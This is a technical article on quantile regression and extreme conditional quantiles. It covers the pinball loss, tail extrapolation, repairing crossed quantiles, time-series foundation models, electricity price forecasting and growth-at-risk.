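# Quantile regression for probabilistic forecasting and extreme conditional quantiles: methods and limits

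## Quantiles, the pinball loss and heavy tails

Quantile regression is a statistical method for estimating the value that an outcome will stay at or below with a chosen probability, say 90 or 99 per cent, given a set of predictors. Ordinary regression instead estimates the average outcome among cases that share the same predictors. The economists Gilbert Bassett and Roger Koenker introduced quantile regression in 1978. Its uses in the tails of a distribution include estimating value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only 1 or 5 per cent of periods, and studying what drives very low birthweights (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016, *Extremal Quantile Regression*).

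Both uses concern rare outcomes, for which there are few data. A high enough quantile may exceed every observation in the sample, so estimating it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides such assumptions.

### The conditional quantile

Write Y for the outcome, x for the predictors, and F(y|x) for the probability that Y is at most y when the predictors equal x. The conditional quantile at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, is

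Q(τ|x) = the smallest y for which F(y|x) ≥ τ.

The word "smallest" matters when F has jumps. In an example from Arellano's (2009) lecture notes, *Quantile methods*, Y takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. F is 0.2 at 1 and 0.4 at 2, so it never equals 0.25, and the 0.25-quantile is 2, the smallest value where F is at least 0.25. For upper tails it is often easier to use the exceedance probability p = 1 − τ, the chance that the outcome lies above the quantile.

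The conditional mean averages over all outcomes, so a few very large values can shift it a lot. A quantile depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. Koenker (2017) notes in *Quantile regression 40 years on* that moving probability around above the median, or around below it, leaves the median unchanged as long as none crosses it.

A predictor can also affect the mean and the quantiles of Y differently. In the textbook normal regression, Y has mean x′β (a weighted sum of the predictors) and a constant standard deviation σ. Its quantiles are x′β + σz, where z, the standard normal quantile, is 0 at the median, 1.28 at τ = 0.9 and 2.33 at τ = 0.99. The quantile lines are parallel, and the mean and σ determine all of them. If the spread grows with a predictor, the lines fan out, and that predictor has a larger slope at τ = 0.99 than at the median.

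*Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) cites an analysis of US births by Abrevaya in which smoking and a lack of prenatal care lowered the low quantiles of birthweight much more than the central ones. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) makes the general point that regressions for the mean or for moderate quantiles carry little information about extreme events, because the predictors that shift the centre of a distribution need not be the ones that shift its extremes.

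### The pinball loss

With a plain list of numbers, one finds a quantile by sorting and counting. Sorting does not carry over to regression, where nearly every case may have its own x. The way round this is to write the quantile as the solution to a minimisation problem. The mean already has such a form, since it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For the quantile, the pinball loss takes the place of squared error:

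ρ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}), where u = y − a.

In this formula, a is the guess, y is the outcome, and 1{u < 0} equals 1 when u is below zero and 0 otherwise. The loss is τ per unit of distance when the outcome is above the guess and 1 − τ per unit when it is below. At τ = 0.5, the two rates are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.99, the loss per unit is 99 times as large for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high.

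To see why the τ-quantile minimises the expected loss, raise the guess a very slightly. Outcomes above a, which make up a share 1 − F(a), become cheaper at rate τ. Outcomes at or below a, a share F(a), become dearer at rate 1 − τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

−τ(1 − F(a)) + (1 − τ)F(a) = F(a) − τ.

The slope is negative while F(a) is below τ and positive once F(a) is above it, so the expected loss is smallest where F(a) = τ. If F stays flat at height τ over some interval, every guess in the interval gives the same expected loss, and by convention the quantile is the smallest of them. The argument is the same for a given x, with F(a|x) in place of F(a).

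For example, suppose the five observations are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20, and τ = 0.8. The pinball loss is 0.8 for each unit an observation lies above the guess and 0.2 for each unit it lies below.

| Guess a | Cost of observations above a | Cost of observations below a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 15.4 |
| 7.6 (the mean) | 10.24 | 2.56 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 14 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
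| 20 | 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

Exactly four fifths of the observations are at or below 8, so every value from 8 to 20 minimizes the average pinball loss, and the 0.8-quantile is the smallest of these, 8. Replacing the 20 with 200 leaves the quantile at 8 but raises the mean from 7.6 to 43.6.

The minimiser is 20 at τ = 0.9, and it is still 20 at 0.99 and 0.999999. In a sample of n numbers, the minimiser at every level above 1 − 1/n is the largest observation, so raising τ further does not change it.

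### The linear model

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, carried this minimisation over from a single number to a linear function of the predictors. The model is

Q(τ|x) = x′β(τ),

with a separate vector of coefficients β(τ) at each level. The estimate of β(τ) is the vector b that minimises the sum of ρ(yᵢ − xᵢ′b) over the n observations. The normal regression above is a special case, in which the slopes are the same at every τ and only the intercept changes. Linearity is less confining than it sounds, since x may include powers, splines or interactions of the original predictors. Nor is the loss tied to linear functions: a random forest or a neural network can minimise the same sum.

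The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so the usual calculus of least squares does not apply. The problem is nonetheless easy for a computer, because it is a linear programme, meaning the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Split each residual into a positive part u⁺ and a negative part u⁻, neither below zero. Then choose b and all the parts so as to minimise

the sum of τuᵢ⁺ + (1 − τ)uᵢ⁻, subject to yᵢ − xᵢ′b = uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻ for every i.

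The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, and later interior-point methods both solve problems of this form. The median version is much older. Boscovich and Laplace worked on a constrained form of it in the 18th century, and Edgeworth published an algorithm in 1888 that anticipated the simplex method. According to Koenker, he and Bassett knew of nobody before them who had thought levels other than the median worth modelling.

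The solution typically passes exactly through as many observations as there are coefficients. If the model has d coefficients, including an intercept, and N observations lie strictly below the fitted surface, then nτ must lie between N and N + d. With n = 1,000, three coefficients and τ = 0.99, between 987 and 990 observations lie below the surface, three on it and seven to ten above. The fit generalises a sample quantile in that roughly a share τ of the data lies below it. This holds only for the sample as a whole, so if the true quantile is not linear in x, the fit can still be too high in one region and too low in another.

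Quantiles also pass unchanged through any increasing transformation. If g is increasing, then

the τ-quantile of g(Y) given x = g(Q(τ|x)).

This property, called equivariance, holds because Y is at most Q(τ|x) exactly when g(Y) is at most g(Q(τ|x)), so the two events have the same probability. In the five-number example, the 0.8-quantile of the logarithms is ln 8, and taking the exponential recovers 8. The mean lacks this property, since averaging the five logarithms and taking the exponential gives about 5.4, while the mean is 7.6. One can therefore model a skewed outcome on a logarithmic scale and convert the quantiles back without a correction. However, a straight line for ln Y is an exponential curve for Y, so linear models fitted on the two scales will generally give different quantiles, and at most one of them can be exactly right unless the quantile does not vary with x.

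### Heavy tails and the tail index

Nothing so far has restricted the distribution of Y. Estimating quantiles beyond the data requires some restriction, and the most common one is a heavy tail, in which the exceedance probability falls roughly as a power of the outcome:

Pr(Y > y) = ℓ(y) · y^(−1/ξ), with ξ above zero.

The number ξ is the tail index, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The factor ℓ(y) is slowly varying, which means that for any fixed multiple t, the ratio ℓ(ty)/ℓ(y) approaches 1 as y grows. A constant ℓ, which gives a pure power law, is slowly varying, and so is ln y. Doubling y from 10 to 20 raises ln y by 30 per cent, but doubling y from one million to two million raises ln y by only 5 per cent. Each doubling of y multiplies the power term by the same factor, 2^(−1/ξ), so the power term determines the shape of the tail when y is large enough.

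The definition does not specify how far into the tail is far enough. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) use it in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* to decide what counts as a power law in network data. They stress that it constrains only the limit, so the distribution may have any shape below any threshold, however high. They conclude that no hypothesis test on a finite sample can establish whether the tail is of this kind.

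The same law is more useful for forecasting when written in terms of quantiles. Q(1 − p) grows like p^(−ξ), again up to a slowly varying factor, so making the event ten times rarer multiplies the quantile by about 10^ξ, which is 1.8 when ξ = 0.25 and 10 when ξ = 1.

Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/ν, so the Cauchy distribution (ν = 1) has ξ = 1. The normal and exponential distributions both have ξ = 0 because their tails fall faster than any power. The table gives upper quantiles for the standard version of each distribution.

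| Distribution | ξ | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| Exponential | 0 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 9.21 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | 3.75 | 7.17 | 13.03 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 31.8 | 318 | 3,183 |

The exponential quantile is above that of Student's t at p = 0.01 but below it at p = 0.001. A tail index describes how fast quantiles grow, and says little about how large they are at any given level. Because of the slowly varying factor, the two tenfold reductions in p multiply the Student's t quantile by 1.91 and then 1.82, compared with a limiting factor of 1.78. Convergence is far slower with 30 degrees of freedom, where the step from p = 0.01 to p = 0.001 multiplies the quantile by 1.38 and the limiting factor is 1.08. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe that distribution as very close to the normal, and it behaves like a normal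 distribution at the levels most people care about.

When ξ is negative, the outcome has a finite upper limit, as with the uniform distribution. Terms and signs vary between papers. *On Asymptotic Properties of the Separating Hill Estimator* (2015) uses "tail index" for 1/ξ, which is large when the tail is light. Chernozhukov and colleagues at one point list the exponential among distributions with negative ξ, because they work with lower tails and the exponential stops at zero on that side. Many authors, including Voitalov and colleagues, use "heavy-tailed" in a wider sense that includes the lognormal, whose ξ is 0. Methods that extrapolate along a power law need a tail that is heavy in the narrower sense, with ξ above zero.

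If ξ is 1 or more, the outcome has no finite mean. The expected pinball loss is then infinite for every guess a, so it cannot be used to compare guesses. Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, subtract the loss of the guess zero, which gives ρ(y − a) − ρ(y). The size of this modified loss never exceeds |a| times the larger of τ and 1 − τ, however large y is. They prove that the conditional quantile minimises its expected value, provided that the quantile has a finite average over the predictors. The subtracted term does not involve a, so it does not change the fit to any sample. Quantile regression therefore has a well-defined target even when the outcome has no finite mean for mean regression to estimate.

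### The generalized Pareto distribution

Another way to describe a tail is to fix a high threshold u and look only at the amounts by which observations exceed it. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, built a method for the upper tail that requires a condition which, by his account, all common continuous distributions satisfy. Under that condition the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) once the threshold is high:

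Pr(Y − u > z, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is positive and depends on the threshold. The shape ξ is the tail index again, but it may now have any sign. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential tail e^(−z/σ), and for negative ξ the probability reaches zero at a finite z. The GPD covers light and bounded tails as well as heavy ones. It does not cover the Poisson and geometric distributions, both common models for counts, which fail the condition because their probability comes in jumps that never become small relative to the remaining tail.

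A quantile formula follows by inversion. Let p₀ be the probability that Y exceeds u. For a value q above u, the probability that Y exceeds q is about p₀(1 + ξ(q − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Set this equal to the target p and solve for q:

Q(1 − p) ≈ u + (σ/ξ)[(p₀/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(p₀/p) when ξ = 0. In practice, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, one usually picks the number k of tail observations, places u just below them, and takes p₀ = k/n. A small k makes the estimates noisy, and a large k brings in observations that are not yet in the tail.

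Suppose that n = 1,000 and k = 50, so that p₀ = 0.05, and that u = 10 and σ = 4. For p = 0.001 the formula gives 25.6 if ξ = 0, 36.5 if ξ = 0.25 and 58.6 if ξ = 0.5. For p = 0.0001 the three estimates are 34.9, 69.7 and 180.9. A real fit would usually pair a larger ξ with a smaller σ, which narrows the gaps somewhat, but the estimate at p = 0.0001 still depends mostly on ξ. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* calls ξ the hardest feature of a tail to estimate. All estimators of ξ use the same few large observations. In a regression the threshold, the scale and the shape may each depend on x, and the formula then gives Q(1 − p|x).

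### Central, intermediate and extreme quantiles

Whether a quantile needs a formula of this kind depends less on τ than on np, the expected number of observations above it. Chernozhukov separates three cases by how p behaves as the sample size n grows. For a central quantile, p stays fixed. For an intermediate quantile, p shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that np still grows without limit. For an extreme quantile, p shrinks so fast that np converges to a finite number. In the first two cases, the linear model's estimates are approximately normally distributed. In the third, their distribution comes from extreme value theory and is generally skewed.

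An actual sample has a fixed n and p, so the labels are a choice of which approximation to trust. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest treating "np grows without limit" as np of at least 30, which puts the border at τ = 0.97 for n = 1,000.

| Level τ | p | np for n = 1,000 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | central |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50 | intermediate |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 | extreme |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | extreme |
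| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | extreme, usually above every observation |

If the observations are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 lies above the true 0.999-quantile is 37 per cent. For the 0.9999-quantile it is 90 per cent. With n = 100,000, however, the 0.99-quantile has 1,000 expected exceedances and is easy to estimate. The term "extreme" is not used uniformly. Engelke and colleagues keep it for levels beyond the highest data point, which would exclude the 0.99 row. There is less disagreement about the practical consequence. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026), for example, treats regression coefficients as too unreliable to estimate at levels as high as 1 − 1/n, and extrapolates from an intermediate quantile instead.

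The count np can also overstate how much data supports a regression estimate near a given x, because it refers to the whole sample. Splitting the 1,000 observations into ten equal groups and estimating the 0.99-quantile separately in each leaves only one expected exceedance per group. The linear model avoids this by pooling all the observations, but it assumes that the quantile is linear in x even where hardly any data lie above that quantile.

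## Turning fitted quantiles into a predictive distribution

A quantile regression at one level gives one number for each x. A predictive distribution needs Q(τ|x) at every τ between 0 and 1, and forecasters usually approximate it in four steps. They first fit quantiles at a grid of levels, such as 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, and then correct any fitted values that decrease as the level rises. Next they interpolate between neighbouring levels, and finally they choose a shape for the tails outside the grid. Minimising the pinball loss determines only the fits in the first step. The forecaster has to decide how to do the other three, and for rare outcomes the choice of tail matters most.

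### Why separately fitted quantiles cross

The true 0.95-quantile can never lie below the 0.90-quantile, but separately fitted estimates can violate this order because each regression minimises only its own pinball loss. Any two straight lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. If the fitted 0.90 line is 2 + x and the fitted 0.95 line is 3 + 0.8x, both equal 7 at x = 5, and beyond that point the 0.95 line is below the 0.90 line. With 1,000 observations, only about 50 lie between the two lines, so a few unusual cases can tilt one line enough to cause a crossing inside the range of the data.

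Linear fits with an intercept do not cross at the average of the predictors, x̄, as Bassett and Koenker showed in 1982. The reason is easy to see once the pinball loss over the whole sample is written as

τ · n(ȳ − x̄′b) + the sum of max(xᵢ′b − yᵢ, 0),

where ȳ is the average outcome. The level τ appears only in the first term, where it multiplies the fitted value at x̄. Raising τ rewards a higher fitted value at x̄ and changes nothing else, so the fit at that point can only rise or stay where it is. Crossings therefore turn up away from the centre of the data, and most often between levels that are close together.

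*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes two causes of crossing between fitted quantiles. One is sampling noise, which fades as the sample grows. The other is a wrong model, such as a set of straight lines when the true quantiles are curved. With a wrong model, even the best-fitting lines may cross, and more data will not prevent this.

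### Repair by sorting

Their remedy is to sort. Suppose that five levels have been fitted at some x, with the results in the third column.

| Level | True quantile | Fitted | Sorted | Crossed values averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 0.94 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12.5 |
| 0.96 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.98 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Average absolute error | | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

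The formal version, called rearrangement, applies to the whole fitted curve. If the level U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the fitted curve evaluated at U is a random number whose quantiles form the repaired curve. On a fine, evenly spaced grid, this amounts to sorting the fitted values.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the fitted curve's average absolute error, root mean squared error or largest error across levels, at any sample size and for any estimation method. If the fitted curve falls over some stretch while the true curve rises throughout, the squared error strictly shrinks. The guarantee covers the curve as a whole, so the estimate at a single level can still get worse. If the true 0.92-quantile in the table were 12.9, sorting would replace a nearly perfect 13 with 12. Sorting also doesn't change a curve that is already in the right order,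 even if its values are wrong.

Sorting cannot increase the pinball loss either. Summed over the grid for an outcome y, the loss equals the sum of τⱼ(y − qⱼ) plus the sum of max(qⱼ − y, 0), where qⱼ is the forecast at level τⱼ. Sorting leaves the second sum unchanged and minimizes the first by pairing the largest forecasts with the largest levels. The gain is small, however, because swapping two crossed forecasts reduces the loss only by the difference between their levels times the size of the crossing. In the table, the total reduction is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.06. A model can therefore score well on average and still imply negative probabilities in places.

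Sorting helps more when the fits are noisier. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated the earnings distributions of 11,637 American men, 2,461 of them Vietnam veterans, and found the worst crossings among the veterans, the smaller group. In 5,000 simulated samples from a similar design, sorting cut the largest error in the veterans' quantile curve by 14 per cent and the average absolute error by 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent and roughly zero for the non-veterans. Isotonic regression, a standard repair that averages the crossed values, did slightly less well because it leaves flat stretches where true quantile curves usually rise.

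When the underlying curves do not cross, the sorted estimate has the same large-sample distribution as the original one, so the usual confidence intervals still apply. Crossings that persist in large samples are a warning sign, and the paper recommends a more flexible model when they occur. As a simple check, it suggests seeing whether the sorted curve leaves the confidence band around the unsorted one.

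### Keeping the order by construction

One can also prevent crossings during the fit. Roger Koenker and Pin Ng proposed in 2005 to estimate several levels together, constraining each fitted quantile to be at least as high as the one below it. This constraint is linear in the coefficients, so the problem remains a linear programme. If two linear functions are in the right order at every corner of a box, they are in order everywhere inside it, so the constraint need only be imposed at the corners, although their number doubles with each predictor. Unlike sorting, joint fitting lets neighbouring levels inform each other's estimates, but a badly estimated level can also distort its neighbours. Joint fitting also requires a new fit, whereas sorting works on the output of any model.

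Xuming He's 1997 proposal is more restrictive. It models the quantile as m(x) + s(x)c(τ), with s(x) positive and c(τ) increasing, so x can only shift and stretch a distribution of fixed shape. This prevents the quantiles from crossing, but it also rules out a predictor that changes the lower tail without changing the upper tail, as may happen with birthweight.

A model can output the whole quantile function as a spline. In the version that Jan Gasthaus and colleagues at Amazon published in 2019, a neural network produces the positions of a set of knots and a non-negative slope for each piece between them. Training minimizes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels. The resulting function of τ is piecewise linear and never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross and need no interpolation between levels. But the last piece is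 a straight line that ends at τ = 1, so every forecast has a finite upper limit.

The simplest method is to pick a parametric family and choose the member whose quantiles come closest to a few fitted ones. This keeps the quantiles in order, interpolates between them and supplies the tails. But the tails then depend on the choice of family and on fitted quantiles much nearer the centre, so small errors in those quantiles can become large errors in the tails. For example, if a symmetric forecast has a median of 0 and fitted 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles of 1 and 2.88, the matching Student's t distribution has 4 degrees of freedom and a 0.999-quantile of 9.7. Raising the fitted 0.95-quantile by 7 per cent, to 3.08, changes the match to 3 degrees of freedom and raises the 0.999-quantile by 38 per cent, to 13.4.

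### Between the levels and beyond them

Most software interpolates linearly, which spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. This does little harm in the middle of a distribution if the grid is fine. In an upper tail, the quantile function usually curves upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. For example, the 0.95- and 0.99-quantiles of the standard Cauchy distribution are 6.3 and 31.8. Linear interpolation puts the 0.98-quantile at 25.4, but the true value is 15.9. The error is much smaller for the exponential distribution, where interpolation gives 4.20 and the true value is 3.91. Interpolating the logarithm of the quantile against the logarithm of the exceedance probability p, the natural scale for a power law, recovers 15.9 for the Cauchy.

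Beyond the outermost fitted level, there is no second quantile to interpolate towards. The table shows four ways to extrapolate when the highest fitted levels are 0.90 and 0.95, with quantiles of 10 and 14.

| Rule beyond the 0.95 level | 0.99-quantile | 0.999-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | 14 | 14 |
| Extend the last straight line | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Exponential tail: each halving of p adds 4 | 23.3 | 36.6 |
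| Power law: each halving of p multiplies by 1.4 | 30.6 | 93.5 |

All four rules match both fitted quantiles and have the same pinball loss at levels up to 0.95, so a score computed on the grid cannot distinguish between them. The first rule puts 5 per cent probability on the value 14 and none above it, and the second implies that the outcome can never exceed 18. Neither is plausible for a heavy-tailed outcome, but many interpolation routines use one or the other by default, so it is easy to adopt them by accident. The last two rules are generalized Pareto tails, with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.49. A more careful forecaster would estimate ξ and the scale from the exceedances, possibly as functions of x.

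### Forests, boosting and neural networks

None of these steps requires a linear function. Nicolai Meinshausen's quantile regression forest, from 2006, estimates the whole conditional distribution at once. It grows several hundred decision trees, each on a random resample of the data. To forecast at x, it finds the leaf that contains x in every tree and shares out a weight of one equally among the training cases in that leaf. Averaging over the trees gives each training case i a weight wᵢ(x), and the estimated distribution is

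F(y|x) = the sum of wᵢ(x) over the cases with yᵢ ≤ y.

Because the quantiles all come from this one function, they never cross. They also never exceed the largest outcome in the training data. If the weight at some x falls equally on 50 cases, every level above 0.98 returns the largest outcome among those 50, so the forest reaches its limit at a much lower level than the full sample size would suggest. It still adapts to the centre and spread of the data without assuming a particular shape for them.

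Gradient boosting fits a separate model for each quantile level, using many small trees that each slightly correct the current fit. Each new tree is fitted to the negative gradient of the pinball loss, so at high levels the cases above the current fit count far more than those below it. A common refinement then sets each leaf's value to the τ-quantile of its residuals. In a leaf of 20 cases, the 0.99-quantile is the largest residual. Because the models are separate, boosted quantiles can cross, as linear ones can, and the usual fix is to sort them.

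A neural network can estimate quantiles at many levels at once by minimising the sum of their pinball losses. The quantiles share every layer except the last, and this sharing tends to make crossings rarer but does not prevent them. The network can prevent them by outputting the lowest quantile followed by positive increments. At high levels there are few exceedances to learn from, so a flexible network can overfit to individual ones.

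### Pretrained time-series models

Since about 2024, much of the work on neural quantile forecasts has moved to pretrained models, also called time-series foundation models. Developers train such a model once on millions of series from many fields, and users can then forecast a new series from its recent history without fitting anything. Two families of these models switched to quantiles from other outputs. The original Chronos predicted categories from a fixed vocabulary, while its successor Chronos-Bolt predicts quantiles, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of calibration in these models. Moirai 1.0 predicted a mixture of standard distributions. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mixture was complicated to train and less effective in practice, and replaces it with quantiles.

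The current versions differ a good deal in how far into the tails they go.

| Model | Developer | Levels | Probability outside the outermost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 21: 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.99 | 2% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI and Johannes Kepler University Linz | 99: 0.01 to 0.99 | 2% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | 20% |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | 20% |

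Chronos-2 obtains quantiles at any other level by linear interpolation (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026). *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) notes that the two outer levels allow all the percentiles to be recovered this way. Every percentile from 0.96 to 0.98 then lies on a single straight line, and for a heavy-tailed series these will tend to be too high, as in the Cauchy example. Interpolation is not possible beyond 0.99. For TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0 the limit is 0.9, so their native output does not include the 0.95-quantile that most risk measures start from.

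All four belong to the quantile regression family, since they train on the pinball loss or a close relative of it. Series can differ greatly in scale, as web requests in the millions and temperatures do. Chronos-2 therefore subtracts each series' mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic far from it. It computes the loss on this scale and converts the forecasts back at the end. This is valid because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the quantile at the same level of the transformed variable. TiRex-2 does much the same.

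*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) also puts a soft cap on the influence of training samples with very high loss, so that outliers do not dominate the updates. At a high quantile level, though, these are often samples whose outcome landed far above the forecast, and the 0.99-quantile depends on giving them full weight. If training at τ = 0.99 halved the weight of every outcome above the forecast, the minimiser would move to about the 0.98-quantile, and exceedances would be about twice as frequent as intended. The real effect depends on how often the cap binds, and is probably much smaller.

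Forecasts many steps ahead can also understate uncertainty. Moirai 2.0 forecasts a block of future values, appends the forecast to the history and continues from there. Because it predicts nine quantiles per step, it extends the history in nine ways, obtains nine quantiles from each, and reduces the resulting 81 candidates to nine by taking their quantiles. Liu and colleagues designed this to preserve the uncertainty that is lost when a model feeds back only its median, but some is still lost. For a random walk with standard normal steps and a model whose one-step forecasts are perfect, the 0.9-quantile of the 81 candidates at the second step is 1.37, while the true value is 1.81. The nine quantiles contain no value beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 levels, so the second step never starts from the most extreme outcomes of the first. Moirai covers several steps in each pass, so these losses occur less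 often.

Independent tests are at least consistent with this. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM were often the most accurate models but became over-confident at long horizons. TiRex had the steadiest calibration, though it erred on the side of caution, and Chronos-2 had the best balance of accuracy and calibration. The paper attributes the differences between models to architecture. Share prices were among the hardest series for all of them. Older versions of TimesFM also forecast the horizon one piece at a time, whereas TimesFM-3 forecasts all of it in a single pass. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, credit this change with removing the build-up of errors from one piece to the next.

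The leading models score close together on public benchmarks. Fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, measures how much a model's pinball loss improves on that of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Podest and colleagues report improvements of 47.3 per cent for Chronos-2 and 45.5 per cent for TiRex-2, with each model winning about half the tasks. On GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 tasks, TiRex-2 had the lower CRPS, 0.467 against 0.485, when both had trained on comparable data. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3, released in August 2026 with 330 million parameters, ranked first among pretrained models on both benchmarks and on a third. Moirai 2.0 ranked fifth of 37 on GIFT-Eval in late 2025. These averages hide large differences between fields. For example, Salesforce's *Introducing MoiraiAgent* describes Chronos-2 as strong on energy and cloud-computing data but weak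 on data from nature.

These rankings contain almost no information about extremes, because both benchmarks compute their probabilistic scores at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Ansari and colleagues also checked intervals meant to cover 90, 95 and 98 per cent of outcomes. Among the models that output such levels, Chronos-2 was best in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence for its 0.01 and 0.99 levels on average over many series, but weaker evidence for any one series, since intervals that are too wide for calm series and too narrow for volatile ones can still cover the right share overall. Pretraining greatly increases the number of exceedances available for estimating each level, but they come from other series, whose tails may be lighter or heavier than those of the series being forecast.

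### Averaging forecasts of electricity prices

Electricity prices suit quantile methods well. Power is costly to store, so a shortage can multiply the price within hours, and a surplus can push it below zero. The field also has many competing point forecasts. Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron proposed a simple way to turn a set of them into a distribution, which they called quantile regression averaging. The predictors in the regression are the point forecasts themselves:

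Q(τ|f₁, …, fₘ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)f₁ + … + βₘ(τ)fₘ.

The forecaster first runs several models over a past period and stores their hourly price forecasts. A quantile regression of the actual prices on those forecasts gives a set of weights for each quantile level, and the fitted equations then turn the next day's point forecasts into predicted quantiles. The weights may differ between levels, so a model that reacts strongly to scarcity can get more weight at 0.95 than at the median. The method does not require a specified distribution for the forecast errors. In the original study, the resulting intervals were more accurate than those of the best individual model, while intervals built around a simple average of the forecasts were not significantly more accurate.

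The best-known test of the method was the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014). In the price track, teams received past hourly prices for one zone and forecasts of demand, and had to submit 99 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each of the next 24 hours. Of the 15 successive tasks, the first three were for practice and the other twelve were scored by the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. The top two teams both used variants of quantile regression averaging. Katarzyna Maciejowska and Nowotarski, who came second as Team Poland, also filtered the input data before the quantile regression and processed the quantiles afterwards.

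Twelve days of 24 hours make 288 prices, of which fewer than three should exceed a correct 0.99-quantile. The competition was therefore a fair test of the distribution as a whole but a very weak test of its outermost levels, which also contribute little to the average pinball loss. Exceedances are also scarce in the fitting data. A separate regression for each hour of the day, fitted to a year of data, has 365 observations and between three and four expected exceedances at the 0.99 level, from which it must estimate an intercept and a weight for every model. The point forecasts are also very similar, which makes the individual weights unstable. Bartosz Uniejewski and Weron later added a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero.

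### Growth-at-risk

Macroeconomics has many predictors and very few outcomes, the opposite of electricity. In *Vulnerable Growth*, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) studied how the distribution of future US economic growth depends on financial conditions. They regressed growth over the next quarter and over the next year on current growth and the National Financial Conditions Index. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago computes this index from about a hundred measures of risk, credit and leverage, and the index rises when finance becomes harder to obtain.

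The lower quantiles of growth moved a great deal with the index, and the upper quantiles hardly at all. A summary of the research on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), shows the steepest negative slope at the 5 per cent quantile. The lower quantiles can vary more over time than the upper ones even if the distribution is symmetric in every quarter, because tight conditions go with both a lower mean and a higher volatility. For example, if the mean of a normal distribution falls by 1 percentage point and its standard deviation rises by 0.6, the 5 per cent quantile drops by about 2 points, while the 95 per cent quantile barely moves because the two changes offset each other.

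The paper turns the fitted quantiles into a distribution by fitting a skewed t distribution separately for each quarter. This distribution adds a skewness parameter to the location, scale and degrees of freedom of Student's t. The four parameters are chosen to match the fitted quantiles at 5, 25, 75 and 95 per cent, so none of the four quantiles is left over to check the fit. Estimates beyond the 5 per cent level, such as the size of a one-in-a-hundred contraction, come from the shape of the skewed t family and not from observed contractions of that size.

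The 5 per cent quantile, which policy institutions in many countries have adopted under the name "growth-at-risk", is estimated from little data. Reversing the sign of growth makes it a 0.95-quantile, so p = 0.05, and the sample of 172 quarters from 1973 to 2015 gives np = 8.6. By the counting rule for linear fits, a regression with three coefficients passes through three quarters and leaves between six and eight beyond the fitted surface. About ten quarters thus determine how the worst outcomes respond to financial conditions. These quarters are not independent, since bad quarters come in clusters and the United States had only six recessions in the period.

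*When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the pattern is useful for forecasting. Its data cover thirteen advanced economies and so include more recessions. For out-of-sample forecasts, the paper used the same flexible approach as the original work. To measure the uncertainty of the estimates, it used a fully parametric version, because the quantile approach does not easily provide such a measure. It also controlled for a broad index of real economic activity, because the financial index and the real economy tend to deteriorate together, and a forecaster who already has the real data may learn little from the financial data.

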